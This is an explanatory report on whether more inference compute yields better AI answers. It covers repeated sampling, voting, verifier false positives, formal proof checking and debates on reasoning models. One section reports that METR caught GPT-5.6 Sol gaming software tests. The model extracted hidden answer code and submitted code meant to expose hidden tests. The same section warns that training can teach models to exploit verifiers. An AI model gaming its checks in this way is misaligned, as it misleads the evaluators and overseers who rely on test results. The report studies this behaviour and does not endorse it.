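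A simple example helps explain why small improvements in ability can matter so much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the AI gets right half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and 709 attempts give an even chance of success. With 30 such steps, an even chance would take about 740 million attempts. A model that got each step right 90 percent of the time would need only 16. A better model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, which more attempts cannot do, and on long problems the effect can be very large.

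AlphaCode's results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. A version with no pre-training solved 10.5 percent of the problems after generating 100,000 programs for each. The same design with pre-training on public code solved 12.4 percent with only 1,000 programs for each, so pre-training helped more than making a hundred times as many attempts.

Further training can also help a model solve individual problems it couldn't solve before. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model failed a question in all 1,024 attempts, then answered it correctly in 74 of 1,024 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. However, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes that the gains in single-attempt accuracy from training often come with lower coverage when the model makes many attempts.

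### Coverage in models of 2025 and 2026

Repeated attempts have helped newer models on harder problems less than they helped Llama on MATH. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported on 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of FrontierMath. Coverage was 29 percent after one run and rose with each doubling of the number of runs, to 35, 39, 43, 45 and then 46 percent. The gain per doubling shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. If the gain kept shrinking like that, coverage would level off below 50 percent, though Epoch AI couldn't rule out very slow growth without limit.

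GPT-5's unsolved share fell much more slowly than Llama's. It dropped from 71 to 54 percent over a 32-fold increase in attempts, and even if that average pace had continued, halving the remainder would have taken over 6,000 times as many attempts. Llama's unsolved share on MATH halved with roughly every fourfold increase between 100 and 10,000 attempts. But 32 attempts are too few to show much about problems that GPT-5 might solve once in a thousand attempts.

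Epoch AI therefore drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and had the model try each one 100 more times. It solved none of them. The draw included only problems that no other model had solved either, so these ten were probably harder than the average unsolved problem.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reached 49 percent coverage in 16 runs and solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's collection had solved. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Epoch AI attributes ChatGPT Agent's result to web search, which the other systems lacked.

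However, errors in FrontierMath seriously weaken the GPT-5 figures. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, including corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch's 2025 analysis had allowed for errors in only 10 percent. A model can match a wrong answer key only by accident, so some problems that looked out of reach may have been faulty. Brown and colleagues had earlier found such a case in GSM8K, where the only problem the larger Llama failed in all 10,000 attempts had a wrong official answer.

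FrontierMath also has a harder Tier 4, which had 48 private problems before the correction. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, at its "xhigh" setting together solved 38 percent of the tier, and that one of those runs solved a problem no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version, scored the same 38 percent in its standard evaluation, without the ten extra runs. Together, all runs of all models up to then had solved 20 of the 48 problems.

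OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a score of 98 percent on Tier 4. Epoch AI had by then fixed 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven, so the test wasn't quite the same. But even if all 19 were among the 28 that no model had solved, nine unsolved problems remained unchanged, and a score of 98 percent allows about one miss. Astra therefore appears to have solved at least eight unchanged problems that no earlier run in Epoch AI's count had solved. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to more than half of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its own score is less than ideal evidence. If the score is sound, a better model solved many of the problems that repeated attempts had not.

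Open research problems are harder still. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one long attempt at each of 68 conjectures that had interested the mathematician Paul Erdős, with up to $300 of compute per conjecture. Astra resolved 3 percent of them, and the other four systems resolved none. Epoch AI reports that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October 2026. One failed attempt, even an expensive one, is therefore poor evidence that a problem is out of reach. But the later solutions may have come from other systems, other methods or human mathematicians, so they don't show what more attempts alone would have achieved.

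### Telling a tiny chance from none

No experiment can prove that more attempts would never solve a problem. After *n* failures in a row, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3 percent after 100 failures and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Epoch AI concedes that its own tests can't distinguish a small chance from zero.

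Taken together, the 1,000 fresh failures on GPT-5's ten unsolved problems imply, at the same level of confidence, that its average chance of solving one of them on a given attempt was below about 0.3 percent. One of the ten could still have had a 2 percent chance, but not all ten could.

For most purposes the exact value doesn't matter. A user who can afford 1,000 attempts gains almost nothing from a chance of one in a billion. The difference would matter to someone who expects attempts to become a million times cheaper, but only on problems where *p* isn't even smaller. So the objection shows that coverage might keep rising, but gives no reason to expect a rise at a price people would pay.

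*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a more useful measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with probability τ or more on a single attempt. One model might have a 50 percent chance on each problem, while another always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Both average 50 percent with one attempt. At a τ of 10 percent, the first model covers every problem, but at 90 percent it covers none. The second covers half at either setting. For someone who can pay for 10,000 attempts per problem, a sensible τ would be about 0.03 percent, because that chance per attempt makes at least one success 95 percent likely.

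An experiment could settle whether coverage keeps rising up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It would need a current model and a corrected set of problems whose answers are hard to guess and can be checked reliably. The model would retry each problem until it solved it or reached the limit. If each doubling of attempts added about as many newly solved problems as the one before, coverage would still be growing with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If a long run of doublings added none, coverage would have stopped growing for practical purposes.

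The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. GPT-5's 32 runs produced 9,280 answers and left 156 problems unsolved. Attempting each of those problems 10,000 times would produce about 1.6 million more answers, many of them long. Mathematicians would also need to check the problems that remained unsolved for errors, and a stronger model would then need to attempt them. If it solved any in a few attempts, the older model's *p* on those problems had been too low for repetition to help.

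## Choosing the correct answer among many

Higher coverage helps a user without an answer key only if the attempt they pick is one of the correct ones.

Brown and colleagues tested how well three common methods make this choice, reusing the two Llama models' attempts at GSM8K and MATH. The first, majority voting, chose the most frequent answer. In the second, "best-of-N", a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scored every attempt, and the method chose the highest-scoring one. The third combined the two by using the reward model's scores as weights in a vote.

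All three methods improved at first and then levelled off at around 100 attempts. On MATH, the largest gain for the smaller Llama between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent with any method. That is about one more correct choice out of 128 problems, although the attempts included a correct answer for about 20 more problems over the same range.

Brown and colleagues found valid reasoning in correct GSM8K answers, even on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to choose from. They tested only one reward model, with 8 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show how well a current model would choose. The limit on voting applies more widely than this result.

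### Why more votes stop helping

Voting works best when a model's mistakes differ from one another. If the correct answer comes up 20 percent of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 5 percent of the time, the correct answer will win a vote among many attempts, even though four in five of them are wrong. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, while its remaining answers all differ. Ten attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. But if each attempt counts as a vote for its answer, the common wrong answer leads the correct one by an average of 0.1*k* votes after *k* attempts. The standard deviation of this lead is about 0.83√*k*, which grows more slowly than the average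 lead, so with enough attempts the wrong answer is almost certain to win.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The vote returns the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 11.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

These figures assume random tie-breaking. Ten votes are slightly more accurate than one because the scattered wrong answers no longer win. Beyond that, adding votes only makes the common wrong answer more likely to win.

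Bay and Yearick prove that as attempts multiply, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer. On a single problem, the chance that the vote is right approaches 100 percent if that answer is correct and zero if it isn't. Over a benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct.

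They measured this limit on the 500 problems of MATH-500, using the small Llama model's logs from their independence check. With 256 attempts per problem, coverage reached 88 percent, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 attempts. So for more than four in ten problems, the model had produced a correct answer that the vote didn't return.

Voting did help up to that point, since a single attempt was right only about 27 percent of the time. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. Voting got more than twice that share right because wrong attempts often gave different answers, so the correct answer could win without a majority. But on a typical problem, 256 attempts had only about as much variety as 13 equally common answers.

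The paper, a preprint from June 2026, reanalyses logs that Beeching, Tunstall and Rush published in 2024. The proof applies to any model, but the level at which voting stops improving varies between models. In the GSM8K logs from Brown and colleagues, both Llama 3 models had nearly full coverage, but voting levelled off at 87 percent for the smaller model and 97 percent for the larger. A better model can raise this level because its most common answer is correct more often.

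A user might also raise the limit without changing the model, by varying the prompt or sampling tokens more randomly. That could keep attempts from repeating the same mistake, but it could equally reduce agreement on the correct answer. Bay and Yearick propose a test with at least 200 problems and 256 attempts per problem under each of several settings, but they haven't run it.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Two people who solve an equation correctly will write the same number, but two correct proofs of a theorem may have hardly a line in common, and two good essays are unlikely to be identical. For such work, something has to judge each attempt on its merits.

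### When wrong answers pass the check

A verifier can do better than a vote because it can accept a rare answer and reject a common one. How much better depends mostly on how often it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive).

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *f*. Out of all attempts, a share *pc* are correct and pass the check, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass it anyway. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

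$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

Making more attempts doesn't change the probability that an accepted answer is correct. If 1 percent of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones, that probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34 percent. A thousand attempts give about 10 correct answers that pass and 20 wrong ones, and a hundred thousand give about 1,000 and 1,980.

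Problems that need more attempts also need a stricter verifier. If one attempt in 100 is correct, the verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for 90 percent of accepted answers to be correct. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, it can accept only about one in 90,000. If chips became a hundred times cheaper, a user could afford to work on problems a hundred times less likely to be solved in a single attempt, but would need a verifier that accepts wrong answers a hundred times less often to keep the same reliability.

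Adding a different check may make accepted answers much more reliable. If two verifiers each accepted 2 percent of wrong answers and their errors were independent, only 0.04 percent of wrong answers would pass both, and about 96 percent of the accepted answers in the example would be correct. Repeating the same check usually doesn't help, because a wrong program that passes a set of tests once will normally pass it every time.

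However, verifiers built from language models tend to make the same errors. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine models acted as judges and made such strongly correlated errors that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

A user could also choose the most common accepted answer. If the ten correct answers in the example agreed and the 20 wrong ones all differed, the correct answer would appear ten times and each wrong answer once. The 34 percent limit applies to someone who returns the first answer that passes, or who can't compare answers with one another. But wrong answers that share a mistake may pass for the same reason, and then the most common answer would be wrong.

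Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the user needs only about twice as many attempts. Tests of real software can produce both kinds of error. Brown and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems they could check. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so some programs could pass by luck. Leaving those problems out made little difference to the coverage that Brown and colleagues measured.

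### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false positives in programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks, each of which has an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests showed which accepted programs were correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

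One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program from a model called CodeGen returned them, but cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. The extended tests included decimals and exposed the mistake. Other false positives failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates. Several models' programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model for much of 2024. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by returning an attempt that passes, no matter how many attempts it makes.

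Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but many tasks had poor tests. Fewer than 90 percent of the accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a user should allow before giving up. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing for returning no program, and a penalty for a wrong program that had passed the tests, which they varied from zero to eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in this experiment. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because even the first attempt was expected to lose more points than it gained. The calculation treated computing as free, so cheaper chips wouldn't change these limits.

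Later attempts are riskier than the first, even though each is a fresh draw from the same model. The user keeps trying only on tasks where no attempt has passed yet, and most of these tasks are hard.

Stroebl and colleagues present a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval. In it, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87 percent of the time. It solves the other 42 percent only 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. They reject the first attempt at an easy task about 10 percent of the time, and at a hard task about 65 percent of the time. After one rejection, about 83 percent of the tasks still without an accepted program are hard, and after three, more than 99 percent are.

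On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13 percent chance of being correct and about a 22 percent chance of being wrong but passing. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the harm from returning a wrong program is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of returning a correct one. The harm may be that small for someone who reads the program carefully before using it, but probably isn't for someone who installs it on a bank's servers.

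When the penalty was low, the best number of attempts varied between models. It was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models because their false-positive rate rose more gradually. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. Their experiments cover only older models and short programming tasks with human-written tests. Current models would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, though they also work on much harder ones. The formula for accepted answers applies to any model and any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

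### Models that exploit the check

The false positives discussed so far are mistakes that the tests happened to miss. A model can also produce an answer that passes because it exploits a weakness in the test.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It uses such tests to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In other cases, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

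The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

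Cheating would make repeated attempts less reliable, although METR's test didn't study repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and fools the tests once in 20. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt passes will get a cheat about 98 percent of the time.

More attempts give a model more chances to find a weakness in the verifier, and training can make this worse. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scoring procedure accepts, so Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained with an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. A verifier's false-positive rate on an old model's answers may therefore be a poor estimate of its rate on a new model's.

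### Proofs that a computer can check

None of these limits applies to a *sound* verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer. With *f* at zero, every accepted answer is correct, and every gain in coverage produces more usable answers. Proof checkers for formal mathematics come closest to this, which is why Brown and colleagues needed no separate selection step for their Lean results.

By the start of August 2026, OpenAI had applied this to open research problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results for which OpenAI staff helped turn the model's proofs into Lean. The company reported that each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. So readers could check the proofs but couldn't tell how often the method worked.

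A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most results took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs and acknowledged that results without one could contain errors.

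Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. The model produced proofs faster than OpenAI could have them formally checked.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI took down three of the manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

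Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

Seventeen manuscripts out of 722, or about 2 percent, can't serve as an estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians had not had time to read most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was concerned about the proofs that had no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

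Even when there is a Lean proof, someone has to check that it proves the right thing. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that this statement matches the mathematician's intended question or that the accompanying paper gives the same argument.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, is an example. The company published a written proof in September, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the two proofs didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. A mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof still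 has to check it separately.

Formal checking can be practical even for a very hard problem. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. If those times are typical, more computing power could be enough for much of the checking as well as the attempts. At least in mathematics, this would weaken the objection that hardware can only produce more candidates. But the checking works only because people have already built the necessary software, which includes Lean and a great deal of mathematics translated into it.

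Without a formal proof, experts must check the answer, which is much slower. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in which the model had to write a full argument in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In October, the company announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, it has kept the 1,147-page document private while a committee of five physicists checks the proof.

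### How far reliable checking can reach

Writing a formal proof is one of many tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. To check a claimed factorisation of a large number, a computer only has to confirm that each factor is prime and multiply them together. It can check a timetable against a list of requirements, or a Sudoku solution against the rules, just as reliably. On tasks like these, more attempts can produce more usable answers as long as coverage keeps rising.

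Programs can usually be checked only in part. A compiler can confirm that a program is valid code, and tests can confirm that it behaves correctly on the inputs tested, but not on others. If someone writes down exactly what a program must do, a proof in a language such as Lean can sometimes show that the program does it. Most everyday software has no such description, and writing one can take as much work as writing the program.

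Bay and Yearick include numerical answers among the tasks with a good verifier because one can compare them with an answer key. Benchmarks come with a key, but a person asking a new question doesn't have one. There is also no reliable automatic check for most of what people ask a language model, such as whether a contract is fair, what is causing a pain, or how to improve an essay.

Brown and colleagues recommend work on both of the main ways to extend reliable checking. Developers can train better models to judge answers, or they can translate informal problems into a language that a proof checker accepts. Translation gives a stronger guarantee but only suits questions that people can state exactly. Model judges can handle almost any question, but the number of attempts worth making depends on how often they accept wrong answers.

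Repeating Brown and colleagues' selection experiment with current models would show how much judges have improved. The problems should include many that the model solves less than once in 100 attempts, because those make extra attempts worthwhile. If selection accuracy kept rising with coverage up to 10,000 attempts, the plateau they found would look like a weakness of older judges. If it levelled off again, cheaper attempts would still be of little use wherever a judge has to choose the answer.

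Measuring a judge's false-positive rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a judge accepts fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 wrong answers and find that it rejects them all. These answers would have to come from the model the judge will later assess, because that model's mistakes may be unusually convincing.

OpenAI's manuscripts offer a more realistic test. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company will add more Lean proofs as they become available. Researchers could have AI judges assess the manuscripts that don't have one yet, record the verdicts, and compare them with the results of formal checking later. This would show how often a judge accepts a wrong proof in research mathematics, but not how well it assesses contracts or medical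 advice, where the correct answer may take years to emerge or never emerge at all.

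## Whether reasoning models do better than repeated guessing

A user who can't pick the right answer out of a hundred attempts would do better with one attempt that is more likely to be right. Developers have tried to provide this mainly through reasoning models, which use inference compute to produce a long chain of reasoning instead of many separate answers. Researchers disagree about how much of these models' advantage comes from training and how much from the extra compute alone.

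### One long attempt or many short ones

Inference compute can be used in parallel, to make many independent attempts, or serially, to make one attempt longer. In a longer attempt, the model writes out intermediate results, and each new token depends on everything before it, so the model can detect a contradiction, return to an earlier step and try another method. With tools, it can also run a program and use the result.

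Checking each step can greatly reduce the work a problem takes. On the earlier ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time and doesn't check its work succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, or roughly once every 10,000 steps. If it can tell whether each step was right and repeats the wrong ones, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole problem takes about 20.

Even imperfect checking helps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right. If it accepts every correct step and one in five wrong ones, an accepted step is correct with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. All ten are then correct about 16 percent of the time, more than 150 times as often as without checking. But a model that can't recognise its own mistakes gains nothing from checking, and a longer chain may build on an early error.

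The choice between serial and parallel use depends on how the chance of success grows with length. Let *P*(*B*) be the probability that one run with a budget of *B* tokens solves a problem. Splitting the same budget between *k* independent runs gives

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \left(1 - P(B/k)\right)^k$$

On a hard problem, two half-length runs succeed with probability about 2*P*(*B*/2). One long run is therefore better only if doubling a run's length more than doubles its chance of success. This can easily happen when the short run is too short to finish, but it is unlikely when the model finds the answer either quickly or not at all.

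Long chains also take more compute per token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) counts the compute for relating each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the square of the chain's length. Doubling the length of a very long chain therefore more than doubles its compute, while a second separate attempt takes only as much as the first.

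Nineteen open models each made one attempt at every question in five sets of mathematics and science problems. Across the models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute and then flattened, sooner on easy sets than on hard ones. Ninety-seven percent of the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Hard problems probably take longer and also go wrong more often, so this doesn't mean that long reasoning causes mistakes. The flattening appears across different models, each of which stopped on its own, so it is little evidence of what any of them would have achieved by working longer.

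### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with training compute in one chart and with inference compute in the other. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiplied compute by the same factor.

The philosopher Toby Ord explained why this is less impressive than it looks in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. For o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to about 80 percent. At that rate, each gain of ten percentage points requires about 2.15 times as much compute, so going from 70 to 80 percent takes more additional compute than the total needed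 to reach 70.

Ord called exponentially rising cost "the characteristic signature of brute force", though he added that refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too. He found that the curves Brown and colleagues had obtained by simple repetition were often as straight as o1's between about 20 and 80 percent. He guessed that o1 was better than brute force, since it had taken so long to develop, but OpenAI's charts gave little evidence either way.

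The line may also reflect the mix of problems more than the method used to solve them. Suppose an expert who never wastes a step takes a benchmark whose problems need between 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in the token budget would let the expert finish another third of the problems, so the score would rise in a straight line on a chart like Ord's without any guessing.

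A better test would compare whole curves of performance against compute. Ord suggests plotting a new model's curve alongside those for brute force and human performance, over a range of compute where they overlap. Moving a curve to the left only reduces the compute needed for the same results by a constant factor. A steeper curve, or one that levels off higher, would be a more substantial advance. His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning in game-playing programs, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move and halves the exponent in the amount of compute needed. OpenAI's charts for o3, the successor to o1, didn't allow such a comparison on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, because o3's much higher scores came with much more compute.

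### Ord's case that most gains came from inference

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, from October 2025, tries to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. He used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He fitted a line to the reasoning model's accuracy at different response lengths, then measured how far the base model fell below that line at its own, much shorter length. He credited this gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

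On the hardest problems in MATH, training added 6 percentage points and longer reasoning at inference added 28, or 82 percent of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 percent of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 92 percent on a practice version of AIME. On MATH, the longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers, and users pay for the extra length with every answer.

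An earlier analysis by two Epoch AI researchers had attributed the improvement about equally to training and inference. They credited training with the gains that the reasoning model showed with its thinking mode switched off. But even then it wrote about twice as much as the base model, so Ord attributed part of those gains to inference.

Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer chains productively, so his percentages don't mean that users could have got most of the gain by buying more compute for the base model. Testing what length contributes without that training would require giving the base model 30 times as many tokens, in one chain or in separate attempts. If it gained little, most of the improvement would have required training and inference together, and dividing it between them wouldn't mean much.

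Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) uses the slopes of the two o1 charts to compare the returns from reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. At half the slope, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

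Ord checked his rule against OpenAI's later models. In a chart covering o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's accuracy. This matches his rule, because the square root of ten is about three. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, though he only inferred that GPT-5 had used another ten times as much reinforcement learning.

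Such poor returns didn't matter much at first, because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total compute for training by about 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that most further gains from this approach would have to come from using more compute for every answer.

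### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It also claims that such training lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of inference had made possible before. If that is right, reasoning models do more than make existing answers easier to find.

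According to the reply, the figure of 10,000 is not very reliable. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes came from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one academic comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, one method improved with compute more than twice as steeply as another. Doubling the slope of Ord's training curve would cut his estimate from 10,000 to 100, so the figure depends heavily on methods that developers keep improving.

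Epoch AI also argues that the cost of a given level of performance falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether higher spending per answer is always a bad sign. A task that takes a person twice as long will normally take a model more work too, so Redwood proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, this share stays the same, and developers could repeat the improvement without making AI less competitive with human labour. Redwood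 suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they can't confirm that suspicion.

In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted a noticeable slowdown, mainly from 2027. He added that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show it, since developers could keep raising scores by spending more on inference.

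### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested more directly whether training adds anything beyond repeated guessing. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both versions attempted each problem up to 1,024 times.

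The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems not included in the training.

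| Training steps | Correct with one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made correct answers easier to sample but didn't teach the model new ways to reason. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model was also fairly likely to write the kind of solutions that the trained models produced.

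To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model produced at least one valid solution to five of the six such problems on which they could judge it. Programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible, gave similar results.

But the effect is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models were still ahead of the base model on MATH-500 after 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model also solved one that the base model had missed. Such small differences could be due to chance, as could a base model's lead of less than a point.

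Training on solutions written by a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the smaller model would rarely or never have found by itself.

This fits how reinforcement learning works, because the method needs successes to reward. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem, and if it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, all eight will fail about 92 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that favouring a few solutions can make the base model's rarer ones disappear. According to its title, training on problems in a suitable order can overcome the limit.

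### Whether training can add new solutions

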